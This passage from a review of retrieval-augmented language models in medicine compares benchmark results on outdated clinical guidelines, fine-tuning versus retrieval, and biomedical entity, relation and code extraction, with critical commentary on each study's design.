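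Guan and colleagues tested models' memory of old guidelines more directly with TempoMed-Bench, which has 721 multiple-choice questions, each about a recommendation that changed between two editions of a guideline from the same organisation. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know". The table shows how often each of five models chose each option, in per cent. The remaining answers were invalid.

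| Model | Current | Outdated | Either wrong alternative | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |

GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation about five times as often as the two other wrong options combined, so most of its errors were not random guesses. But those two options may have been too easy to reject. For example, one in a question about radiotherapy safety checklists removes human verification altogether.

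Accuracy again fell gradually as the current guideline became more recent, without a sharp drop at each model's training cutoff. The cutoff is therefore a poor guide to which recommendations a model gets right. A model may well miss a change published a year or two before its cutoff.

Doctors sometimes need the old recommendation, for example to understand a past treatment decision or an old trial. Guan and colleagues tested this by changing the year in each question. One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, signs of diabetes and a fatty liver. She has obesity under the 2024 Korean guideline, because her waist measurement confirms excess fat, but not under the 2022 guideline, because her body mass index is below 25.

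Models did much worse on these historical questions, with 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current versions. In another test, the researchers took pairs of old and new recommendations and asked models, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether the guideline in force that year agreed with each recommendation. GPT-5 switched its answers at the right year in fewer than 4% of cases.

### Searching for the right edition

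A simple search helps somewhat. When Vladika and colleagues added the abstract that PubMed ranked first for each of the 512 changed questions, the F1 scores of five models rose by 3 to 16 points, but the best score was only 42.2. The search took the top result regardless of its date, so some of the abstracts may have been outdated.

Guan and colleagues also tested agentic retrieval with two systems, ToolUniverse (a collection of biomedical search tools) and Biomni (a general agent for biomedical research). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

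| Model | Retrieval | Current guideline | Historical guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

The scores without retrieval are higher in this table than in the main test, which also used reordered copies of each question, so the table's scores are comparable only with each other.

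On questions about current guidelines, only GPT-5 with ToolUniverse clearly improved. GPT-4.1's changes of about one point could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5 lost three points with Biomni. Retrieval helped more with historical guidelines, where the models had less built-in knowledge and the questions included the year to look for, but the best combination still answered barely half of these questions correctly.

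In one failed case, the model had to give the follow-up that a 2022 Spanish guideline recommends after treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. Its web search returned that guideline along with several others. Guan and colleagues blame conflicts between the sources, but the model may never have retrieved the recommendation it needed. According to their search log, the record it opened for the right guideline contained only the abstract, which gives no follow-up schedule. A system that searches only PubMed abstracts can likewise find a new edition of a guideline without finding what changed in it.

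### When the updated text is already in the prompt

Zeng and colleagues gave models the updated text, so the models did not have to search for it. Their test, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to individual recommendations, taken from 308 guideline revisions. These include 541 additions, 152 changes of dose or schedule, 149 changes in the strength or certainty of a recommendation, 75 removals and 73 replacements. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 candidate changes from the full texts, and a separate check by the same model removed 140 of them.

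In the main test, the prompt contained the topic, the earlier recommendation and an extract from the updated guideline, with the year of each edition. The model had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then compared the response with a reference version and judged three things:

- whether the response recognised the change, by reflecting its general direction
- whether the response was clinically correct, meaning consistent with the current recommendation
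- whether the response fully incorporated the change, with every clinically important detail

A Spanish guideline on rectal cancer in Guan and colleagues' data illustrates the difference. In 2021, it reserved "watch and wait" (monitoring a patient instead of operating) for trials and selected patients. In 2025, it advised doctors to offer this approach to patients whose tumour has clearly disappeared after initial treatment. A response that recommends offering "watch and wait" after initial treatment recognises the change. But if the response omits the condition that the tumour has clearly disappeared, it does not fully incorporate the change and could lead a patient to forgo necessary surgery.

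The table shows the results for all 14 models, in per cent.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9 | 81.9 | 53.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 91.9 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8 | 78.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
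| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3 | 82.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1 | 91.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise that models recognise a change more often than they fully incorporate it. The gap was 32.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 20.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model. Larger models did better on most measures, but the gap did not shrink significantly with size within each model family. Some gap is unavoidable because full incorporation is a stricter standard than recognition. The share of clinically correct responses matters more for patients. Even with the updated text in the prompt, 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations and 20% of Qwen3-4B's were clinically incorrect.

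Qwen3-4B kept outdated advice in only 5.9% of responses and mixed incompatible old and new advice in 4.5%. Common errors included leaving out a condition, misstating the strength of a recommendation and naming the wrong group of patients. When the prompt contains the new text, keeping outdated advice is therefore a smaller problem than losing detail.

Outdated advice persisted more often when a revision altered an existing recommendation than when it added a new one. Qwen3-4B kept the outdated advice in 10.7% of responses when the strength or certainty of the recommendation had changed, in 10.6% when the recommendation had been extended to more patients, and in 3.0% for additions. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the texts and the years between editions. This supports the view that changed facts are harder for models than new ones.

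Replacements had the lowest rate of full incorporation. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% of removals. However, there were only about 75 of each, and the differences across all types of change were not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

Prompting Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence reduced outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3% of responses and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of responses that fully incorporated the evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. Such an instruction is worth including because it is easy to add, but it doesn't make the model copy the details.

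Two surgeons checked 300 responses without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. They judged that 92.3% recognised the change and 52.0% fully incorporated it. GPT-5 judged that 57.3% of the same responses fully incorporated it. Of the 144 responses that the surgeons found incomplete, 61 (42%) were also clinically wrong. The sample overrepresented some types of change, so these rates do not describe the whole test.

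The study design may have increased the number of omissions. The models were told to give a direct and concise recommendation, and they did worse when the updated recommendation was long. GPT-5 also checked the reference recommendations against the full guideline, whereas the models received only an extract, so some details counted as omitted may never have been in the prompt.

In other respects, ChronoEvo is usually easier for models than real retrieval, because it supplies the right edition of the right guideline, dates both versions, and adds no irrelevant passages. Even with retrieval this good, the best of these models would get about one recommendation in twelve wrong. Developers could limit the harm from omissions by showing the guideline's exact wording beside the model's answer, including which patients it covers and how strong the recommendation is.

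### Changing the model instead

Developers can also update the model itself. In fine-tuning, they continue training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Knowledge editing aims to change what a model outputs about particular facts without affecting its other outputs. Both methods can in principle replace outdated facts in the model's parametric knowledge, which retrieval does not change.

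Huang and colleagues compared these approaches on cancer guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. They asked Qwen3-4B whether each current recommendation was right. When the model wrongly rejected one, they recorded its alternative. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn each pair of current recommendation and alternative into training questions about patients, with explanations.

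They wrote the questions in four formats, with 2,530 training items in each. Three formats present one patient at a time and ask, respectively, for a short answer, a missing term or all the correct options. The fourth, extended matching, presents several related patients and one shared list of options, and the model has to match each patient to the right recommendation.

The main test, SEER-Bench, has 1,992 cases based on US cancer registry records. The model has to work out how far each cancer has spread under current staging rules. A response earns credit for its reasoning only if the answer is right. HealthBench Professional, a test based on real conversations with clinicians, checks whether an update has damaged the model's general medical ability.

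| Method | Right answer | Right answer and reasoning | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning, short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Conventional RAG | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| CARE, a trained form of retrieval | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| RECIPE, knowledge editing | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
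| AlphaEdit, knowledge editing | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Fine-tuning with extended matching did best on all three measures. Conventional RAG raised the share of correct answers by two points but lowered the other two scores. The editing methods damaged general ability most.

This is not a fair comparison of fine-tuning and retrieval in general. The conventional RAG system used one dense retriever and three passages, with no filter or reranker. The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of patient cases with worked explanations, while the RAG system received only background text. The drop in its HealthBench score may also be due to irrelevant passages, since most conversations between clinicians and a chatbot are not about cancer.

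Not all of the gain from fine-tuning comes from learning what had changed. With extended matching, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on cases whose staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions and by 6.3 points on cases whose rules had changed less often. Practice with cancer cases probably explains much of the improvement in both groups.

The extended-matching training set was small, at 1.66 million tokens. When the researchers enlarged the other sets to present as many patients, those sets contained about 2.7 times as many tokens, and training on them still gave lower scores. Human review added roughly $500 per format in each round, with reviewers earning about $2 per item and checking a tenth of the items.

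Developers have to repeat fine-tuning whenever guidelines change. NCCN revises its guideline on the most common type of lung cancer four to six times a year. With retrieval, developers only have to add the new edition, and they can keep the old one for historical questions. A fine-tuned model answers faster because it doesn't search, but it has no retrieved passage to cite. The two methods can be combined, though Huang and colleagues did not test the combination.

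An update must also preserve advice that hasn't changed. One revision of the NCCN guideline on liver cancer changed the definition of high-risk patients but kept the advice to repeat the scan and blood test in six months if both are normal. A model that had learned only that the guideline changed might wrongly give a different interval.

Test questions go out of date as well. MedGUIDE, an earlier benchmark, contains questions based on the 2024 NCCN guidelines. Experts found that the latest guidelines still agreed with 92.2% of its liver cancer questions but only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions. Fine-tuning with extended matching raised Qwen3-4B's score on the liver questions from 63.1% to 82.1% but lowered its score on the lung questions from 32.7% to 23.2%, partly because answers that follow the latest guidelines are marked wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% on the lung questions. If the experts'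 audit is right, it gave an outdated answer to at least 38% of them, because it had learned either the old guideline or the answers in the published test.

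## Extracting entities, relations and codes from biomedical text

In information extraction, retrieval can supply an example of a completed record, a code or fact missing from the text, or the relevant lines of a text too long to process efficiently.

### Four tasks on one sentence

Suppose a hospital note contains the sentence "She takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily for the blood clot that caused her swollen left arm."

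| Task | Right output | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Name the entities | apixaban (drug), blood clot (disease), swollen left arm (sign) | heart failure, which the sentence doesn't mention |
| Extract the relations | apixaban – treats – blood clot; blood clot – causes – swollen left arm | apixaban – causes – bleeding |
| Map a phrase to a code | "swollen left arm" = HP:0010742 | a code that doesn't exist |
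| Pull out a value | dose of apixaban: 5 mg twice daily | a start date, which the note doesn't give |

Apixaban can cause bleeding, but the note does not document that it did so in this patient. A database that cited the note as the source for this relation would contain a false report about the patient.

The code comes from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a catalogue of more than 17,000 signs and abnormalities that geneticists use to compare patients. An ontology arranges its terms from general to specific, so a real code can still be wrong if it is too general or too specific. HP:0000969, for example, covers swelling anywhere in the body, so it is too general for swelling in one particular place.

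Benchmarks divide the second task into relation extraction, where the system receives both entities and only has to name the relation, and triple extraction, where it also has to find the entities.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the system's outputs that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the system finds. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

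If experts marked ten relations in an abstract and a system outputs eight, six of which match, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 67%. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a system usually can't score well by outputting everything or almost nothing.

Most tests count a triple as correct only if both entities and the relation exactly match the reference. They therefore penalize an invented entity no more than a real one with an extra word. Because F1 combines both kinds of error, a low score does not necessarily mean that a model hallucinates, and the score can rise after retrieval without any drop in hallucination.

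### What retrieval can supply

- Similar labelled examples are sentences that experts have already turned into records. They show the model which relation names to use and where a phrase should start and stop.
- Ontology entries and background facts supply what the text leaves out. They help with invented codes and with genes or drugs that have several names.
- Passages from a long record direct the model to the few lines that matter, which helps when it would otherwise miss a value.

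### Learning which example helps

Li, Kilicoglu and colleagues (2024), in *BiomedRAG*, describe a system that retrieves labelled examples and trains its retriever on the language model's own success.

1. Build a library. The system cuts labelled sentences into fragments of about five words and keeps the two fragments of each sentence that are closest in meaning to its label. In "Chitin synthetase was activated by fungal acid proteases", the telling fragment is "was activated by", which signals the relation STIMULATES.
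2. Find candidates. The system cuts the new sentence in the same way and looks up the closest stored fragment for each piece. It adds combinations of these fragments and the most similar complete sentence, all with their labels.
3. Choose one. A scorer ranks the candidates, and the best one goes into the prompt as an example.
4. Generate. The model writes the triple or the relation.

To train the scorer, the system puts each candidate in turn into the prompt for a sentence whose answer it knows, and records the probability that the model gives to the right answer. An ordinary retriever prefers the example that most resembles the new sentence. This one should learn to prefer the example that helps most. The loss, averaged over a batch B of sentences, comes down to

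$$L=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\left|\max_j P_T(d_j\mid x)-\max_j P_{LM}(y\mid d_j,x)\right|$$

where P_T is the scorer's probability for candidate d_j, and P_LM is the model's probability for the right answer y when it sees that candidate. Taken literally, the formula has a weakness. If the scorer gives three candidates 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's probabilities with them are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is only 0.2, although the scorer prefers the first candidate and the second helps most.

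The table gives F1 scores in per cent for two models with 13 billion parameters. DDI covers interactions between drugs, ChemProt covers chemicals and proteins, and GIT covers 22 types of relation in texts on non-drug therapies.

| Task | LLaMA2 | LLaMA2 with BiomedRAG | MedLLaMA | MedLLaMA with BiomedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDI, triples | 79.6 | 80.0 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| ChemProt, triples | 77.5 | 88.8 | 50.5 | 77.0 |
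| GIT, triples | 59.0 | 81.4 | 42.1 | 76.7 |
| GIT, relations only | 79.2 | 89.0 | 67.0 | 86.7 |

The gains on GIT and ChemProt are large, but the trained scorer accounts for little of them. When Li and colleagues replaced it with plain similarity, LLaMA2 still scored 79.2 on GIT triples and 86.7 on GIT relations. Most of the improvement comes from having any relevant example in the prompt. On DDI, where the gain is only 0.4 points, plain retrieval of similar sentences did worse than no retrieval.

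The baselines were also weak. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, scored 86.3 on GIT relations without retrieval, nearly as high as LLaMA2 with BiomedRAG. Because the library came from validation data, the retrieval system may also have had access to more labelled sentences than the models it was compared with.

### Cutting the examples in better places

Five-word fragments often split a statement in the wrong place. "Aspirin treats headache by inhibiting prostaglandin synthesis" becomes "Aspirin treats headache by inhibiting" and "prostaglandin synthesis", which separates the action from its target. *Configurable Semantic Chunking for Biomedical Information Extraction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ahuja, Kacprowski and Shiasi Sardoabi, 2026) replaces the five-word splitting step of BiomedRAG and leaves the rest unchanged.

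Their method moves the edges of a fragment so that it never splits an entity. It also looks for trigger words such as "inhibits" and cuts out the shortest stretch that contains a trigger and an entity for each side of the relation. When two such stretches overlap, the method keeps the one with the higher priority:

$$P=\text{weight of the relation}+\text{bonus for the trigger}$$

A relation's score is its weight, from 1 to 4, plus a bonus of 1 to 3 for the trigger word that signals it. In "Aspirin therapy reduces inflammation by inhibiting COX-2 expression", "reduces" is a vague sign of AFFECTS, which scores 2 + 1 = 3, and "inhibiting" is a clear sign of INHIBITS, which scores 3 + 3 = 6.

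| Dataset | Five-word fragments (F1) | Semantic fragments (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GIT, triples | 74.2 | 82.6 |
| DDI, triples | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| ChemProt, triples | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| ADE, yes/no question on side effects | 88.8 | 87.3 |

The gain on GIT is smaller than it looks. Ahuja and colleagues could not reproduce BiomedRAG's published score of 81.4 and got 74.2 in their own run, which they attribute to differences in hardware and settings. Their comparison is fair because both versions ran under the same conditions, but the improved system scores only about one point above the published original. Its lead over five-word fragments also shrank from 8.4 points to 2.1 when the prompt contained three examples instead of one.

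Most of the gain came from ranking rather than from better boundaries. Ranking the relations added 3.9 points and ranking the triggers added 2.4, while protecting entities added 1.9 and cutting out complete statements added 0.2. The researchers tuned the relation weights on GIT's development data and ranked TREATS first because that dataset is mostly about therapies. This fitted the system to what GIT's annotators tended to mark. The same kind of tuning can lower the score on ChemProt, where the relations are biochemical and several chemicals and proteins often appear within a few words of each other.

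### What the examples teach

A sentence in the GIT dataset reports that an infusion of prostacyclin "attenuates renal ischemic injury in the dog and the rat". The scoring counts the triple (infusion, treats, rat) as correct. A model with good medical knowledge would be more likely to link prostacyclin with the kidney injury, and would lose the point if the reference didn't include that link. Retrieving an example from the same dataset might help the model here, but retrieving a passage from a medical textbook would not.

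Li, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models in Biomedical NLP*, provide the best evidence on what such examples contribute. They tested three models with three retrievers on nine datasets, and the retrievers searched each dataset's own training set. The next table shows MedLLaMA's F1 scores for each part of the triple, with its best retriever for each dataset. In the ADE dataset as used here, each triple links a drug to a side effect or a dose.

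| Dataset | Example in prompt | First entity | Relation | Second entity | Whole triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | No | 81.6 | 95.3 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| ADE | Yes | 76.8 | 91.5 | 47.7 | 34.6 |
| ChemProt | No | 94.7 | 88.1 | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| ChemProt | Yes | 97.4 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 85.7 |
| GIT | No | 88.0 | 74.3 | 52.1 | 42.1 |
| GIT | Yes | 89.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 | 75.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the second entity. On ADE, results for the other two parts of the triple, the drug and the relation, got slightly worse. The model could already identify those two, but it could not write the second entity as the annotators did. In ADE, that entity is often a description of a side effect, so there are many ways to choose where it begins and ends. In one sentence the right answer was "hypotension", but a model given examples from other tasks wrote "hypoxemia and hypotension induced by nimodipine".

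The researchers then mislabelled some or all of the examples, or removed their labels. The table gives F1 scores for triples, using the best combination of model and retriever for each dataset.

| Examples | ADE | ChemProt | GIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 21.3 | 42.1 |
| Correct labels | 36.1 | 86.9 | 75.2 |
| 20% wrong labels | 41.4 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| 80% wrong labels | 39.3 | 47.8 | 74.8 |
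| All labels wrong | 25.6 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| Labels removed | 9.7 | 72.2 | 1.0 |

On GIT, examples with only wrong labels helped almost as much as correct ones, while removing the labels reduced the score to nearly zero. Li, Zhan and colleagues suggest that the template still helps when its content is wrong. This is the most natural reading, because wrong labels should have lowered the score sharply if the examples had helped by supplying facts. Without labels, one model continued the prompt's layout in its answer, writing an entity followed by the words "retrieved sentence".

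ChemProt's scores are harder to explain because they fall as the share of wrong labels rises, then recover when all the labels are wrong. The models had also been trained on such examples. A model trained only on wrong labels may learn to use the layout and ignore the label, whereas a mixture gives it no consistent rule. With 80% wrong labels, precision was still 83% but recall was only 34%, so the model's errors were mostly missed relations. On ADE, examples with only wrong labels did worse than no examples, so developers can't neglect label quality.

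The models were poor at noticing bad examples. When a wrong example had led to a wrong answer on ADE, the model identified it as misleading about 1% of the time. This figure may be unreliable because the published instruction was to output "False" for a misleading example, but the scoring rule counts "True" as correct.

Retrieved examples did not help when the task required facts. On MedMCQA's exam questions, LLaMA3-8B scored 55.9 without retrieval and at most 37.8 when given a similar question from the training set. A similar question rarely contains the fact needed to answer the new one, so it mostly distracts the model.

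The benefit also depends on how well the model handles the format by itself. LLaMA3-8B scored 74.3 on GIT triples without an example and at most 71.0 with one, although it gained more than 60 points on ChemProt. GPT-4, which had no training on these datasets, scored 9.5 on GIT triples in Li, Kilicoglu and colleagues' test. When asked whether sentences described a side effect, it got 41% right, which is worse than guessing between two answers, and BiomedRAG raised this to 75.6%. GPT-4 presumably knew what a side effect was but lacked the dataset's convention for what counts as one, or for how to write the answer.

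Developers still have to decide which examples to retrieve and how many. *MMRAG* (2025) offers several ways to retrieve them. The most similar sentences may all show the same relation, in which case a second or third example adds nothing about other relations. In BiomedRAG, removing the step that diversifies the retrieved fragments lowered the GIT score from 81.4 to 75.3. More examples are not always better. Performance fell from 82.6 to 77.2 with three of Ahuja and colleagues' examples. Comparing retrieval with a baseline that uses the same well-chosen example for every sentence would show how much the search itself adds.

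### Looking up codes

Mapping phrases to codes is different because the model needs a fact that the text does not contain. An HPO code is an arbitrary seven-digit number, and a model that has rarely seen it will guess. According to *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition*, language models learn ontologies imperfectly, and a whole ontology is often too large for the prompt. GPT models beat the best existing tools when researchers gave them a shortlist of relevant terms, but someone had to know in advance which part of the ontology to use. Retrieval can produce that shortlist automatically.

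*Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Garcia, Westerfield and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called RAG-HPO.

1. A language model reads the case report and lists the phrases that describe the patient's abnormalities.
2. Software compares each phrase with a dictionary of more than 54,000 phrases, each with its HPO code. An exact match settles the code at once.
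3. For the other phrases, a dense retriever finds the 20 most similar dictionary entries.
4. The model receives the phrase, the sentence around it and these candidates, and chooses the most specific term that fits.

The reference was a set of 1,792 HPO terms that a genetic counsellor and a medically trained student had assigned to 112 published case reports. The comparison without retrieval covered only some of these reports.

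| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B alone | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3 70B with RAG-HPO | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The best of three older dictionary-matching tools had a precision of 0.70, and each found about half as many correct terms as RAG-HPO. Some of Llama's improvement may come from handling one phrase at a time instead of the whole report, but the improvement is so large that much of it must come from the dictionary.

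Of the 1,624 codes that RAG-HPO assigned, 256 (about one in six) were wrong. Of these, 163 were related to the right term, 86 were unrelated to it, and seven did not exist. In one error, the tool gave "healed tongue lacerations" the code for glossitis, an inflammation of the tongue, when a code for cuts inside the mouth was available. Retrieval thus made invented codes rare (0.4% of the output). Garcia and colleagues could remove the last seven by automatically checking codes against the official list, but this would not catch real codes assigned to the wrong abnormality.

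The tool's safeguard causes some of these errors. It requires the model to choose from the retrieved candidates, so when the search returns nothing suitable, the model has to pick a bad match. Letting the model answer "none of these" would be an obvious improvement.

The language model is still needed after the search because the most similar entry is often wrong. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* compares the top match by vector similarity with GPT-3.5's choice from a list of candidates.

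| Phrase | Most similar term | Term chosen by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Absent ankle jerks | Absent knee jerk reflex | Absent ankle reflexes |
| Pale fundi (the back of the eye) | Pale eyelashes | Depigmented fundus |
| Hand weakness | Shoulder weakness | Hand muscle weakness |

In each case, the similarity scores of the two terms differed by only 0.01. The retriever could not distinguish the ankle term from the knee term, but it included both in its list, and the language model could tell them apart.

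Hospitals code diagnoses with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the same design can restrict a model to valid ICD codes. RAG-HPO's error rates do not apply to ICD coding, however, because an HPO term describes one phrase, whereas an ICD coder has to decide which conditions in a patient's notes to code, and under which rules. A code's description is not enough to make that decision, so a system would also have to retrieve the coding rules. Even a correctly assigned code can be weak evidence of a diagnosis. Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, point out that the standard for diagnosing cancer is the pathology report rather than the ICD code.

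### Background facts about the entities

Retrieved facts can also help a model interpret a relation that an abstract only implies. In *Biomedical Relation Extraction via Adaptive Document-Relation Cross-Mapping and Concept Unique Identifier*, Shang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked a fine-tuned model yes/no questions about whole abstracts, such as whether the HIV drug indinavir impairs kidney function according to the article. The system added short background texts from Wikipedia and NCBI databases. For the indinavir question, the added text listed the drug's side effects, including kidney problems.

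Like BTE-RAG, the system first links each entity to a standard identifier. It then searches only documents filed under that identifier. The table gives F1 scores for two sets of abstracts.

| Background | Chemicals and diseases | Genes and diseases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 87.7 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| Retrieval by identifier | 88.2 | 88.7 |

The model did worse with ordinary retrieval than with no retrieval, which Shang and colleagues attribute to retrieved passages about other entities with similar names. On the chemical questions, ordinary retrieval lowered precision from 82.5% to 76.5%, so a larger share of the relations the model reported were ones the annotators had not marked.

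Background facts can make a model less faithful to the article, even when they concern the right drug. A model that reads that indinavir damages kidneys may answer "yes" whatever the article reports. This did not happen often enough to lower precision on the chemical set, which people had annotated. Retrieval by identifier raised precision slightly, to 83.4%, and recall from 87.3% to 93.6%. The gene set is weaker evidence of faithfulness because it was labelled automatically from relations already recorded in a database, a method called distant supervision. With such labels, a model can be marked correct for giving a known relation that the abstract doesn't state.

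Zhou and Yu (2023), in *High-throughput Biomedical Relation Extraction for Semi-Structured Web Articles*, extracted 248,659 relations from articles about diseases on three medical websites. Software matches the text against a thesaurus to find candidate symptoms, tests and treatments, so the model can't add an entity that isn't there. For a long article, a retriever selects the relevant passages. The model then judges whether the candidate has a given relation to the disease in the article's title, and gives its reason.

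An expert checked 155 candidates. The open model SOLAR, which did the extraction, had an F1 score of 0.882, and GPT-4 had 0.881. These scores are not very informative, because the reported figures imply that 140 of the 155 candidates were right, and a program that accepted all 155 would have scored 0.95. The figures also imply that SOLAR accepted 12 of the 15 wrong candidates and GPT-4 accepted six. The expert had also seen the models' answers before deciding.

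### Finding a value in a long note

Hospital notes contain many facts that the coded parts of a record leave out, such as whether a patient is homeless or has chronic pain. Lopez and colleagues' system, CLEAR, finds these facts by searching for entities instead of similar passages.

1. A language model lists the clinical entities in the notes.
2. The system selects those that bear on the question, such as "homelessness", and adds synonyms from medical ontologies and from GPT-4.
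3. Wherever one of these terms occurs, the system takes about 150 words on either side.
4. A language model reads these extracts and decides whether the condition applies to the patient.

Lopez and colleagues compared CLEAR with ordinary dense retrieval of the five most similar pieces of each note, and with giving the model the whole note. They used six models and 18 variables. The GPT-4 row covers 13 of the variables, taken from the notes of patients in treatment for opioid addiction.

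| | CLEAR | Dense retrieval | Whole note |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, average of the models | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| F1, GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Tokens read per note | 1,100 | 3,800 | 6,100 |
| Seconds per note | 5.0 | 17.4 | 20.1 |

GPT-4 did slightly better when it read the whole note than when it used dense retrieval. Retrieval therefore does not always help when the text fits in the prompt, and a poor search can miss information that the model would have found in the full text. Dense retrieval usually fetched mostly the same text as CLEAR, but when it failed, it had ranked the relevant piece lower. Fetching ten pieces instead of five helped, but CLEAR still did better with five of the six models.

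Much of CLEAR's advantage comes from the first step. When Lopez and colleagues removed it and searched only for synonyms from ontologies and GPT-4, GPT-4's F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.86. The score fell most for substance use disorder, by 0.40. Doctors evidently describe this condition in ways that neither source lists. A hospital building such a system should therefore collect search terms from its own notes.

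The whole-note results come from models available by early 2025, some of which had to read a note in several parts. Newer models may handle long texts better. The average note was only about 6,100 tokens, whereas a patient with a chronic illness may have hundreds of notes. For a whole record, some form of search is still cheaper and is often the only option.

Retrieval can also help produce training data for a model that works without it. Lopez and colleagues trained a small BERT model on CLEAR's output, and it extracted the variables from the addiction notes without retrieval, with an average F1 of 0.90. The small model costs far less to run, but it repeats CLEAR's consistent mistakes.

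Extraction errors matter more when another program uses the result. *Predicting treatment retention in medication for opioid use disorder* used CLEAR to extract 13 features, including homelessness, unemployment and suicidal behaviour, for a model that predicts which patients will stay in treatment. If a note never mentions housing, the safe output is "not recorded". A system that has to answer yes or no will probably output "not homeless", and the prediction model will treat this as a fact about the patient.

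## How much retrieval changes accuracy and hallucination in controlled comparisons

A controlled comparison tests one model on the same questions with and without retrieved text. Published results for medicine range from nearly three times as many correct answers to a loss of seven percentage points in accuracy. Much of that variation comes from differences in how many questions the model could answer without retrieval and how often the search found text containing the answer.

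### MIRAGE and its 18%

In 2024, Xiong and colleagues reported the most quoted favourable figure, a gain of "up to 18%" on their MIRAGE benchmark. They tested six models with and without retrieval. The models reasoned step by step in both conditions, and with retrieval they also received 32 passages from MedCorp, chosen by combining four retrievers. GPT-3.5 improved most, from an average accuracy of 60.7% to 71.6%, which is a gain of 10.9 percentage points, or 18% relative to its original score.

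The table breaks the changes down, in percentage points. The exam column averages MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU.

| Model | Exams | PubMedQA | BioASQ | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −2.2 | +31.0 | +8.3 | +6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | +31.4 | +16.0 | +10.9 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | −0.7 | +32.4 | +10.0 | +8.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | −1.8 | +8.2 | +12.8 | +3.1 |
| Meditron 70B | +1.4 | +3.0 | +8.4 | +3.1 |
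| PMC-LLaMA 13B | +0.1 | +0.2 | +2.1 | +0.5 |

PubMedQA and BioASQ account for 87% of GPT-3.5's gain from retrieval. For these two datasets, a search of MedCorp can often return the abstract of the paper a question was based on. Without retrieval, GPT-4 answered only 39.6% of PubMedQA's three-option questions correctly, not much better than guessing. Exam questions, such as those in MedMCQA and MedQA, are seldom based on a single paper. With retrieval, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 3.2 points on MedMCQA, about three times the standard error of the difference, and by 1.2 points on MedQA, which could easily be chance.

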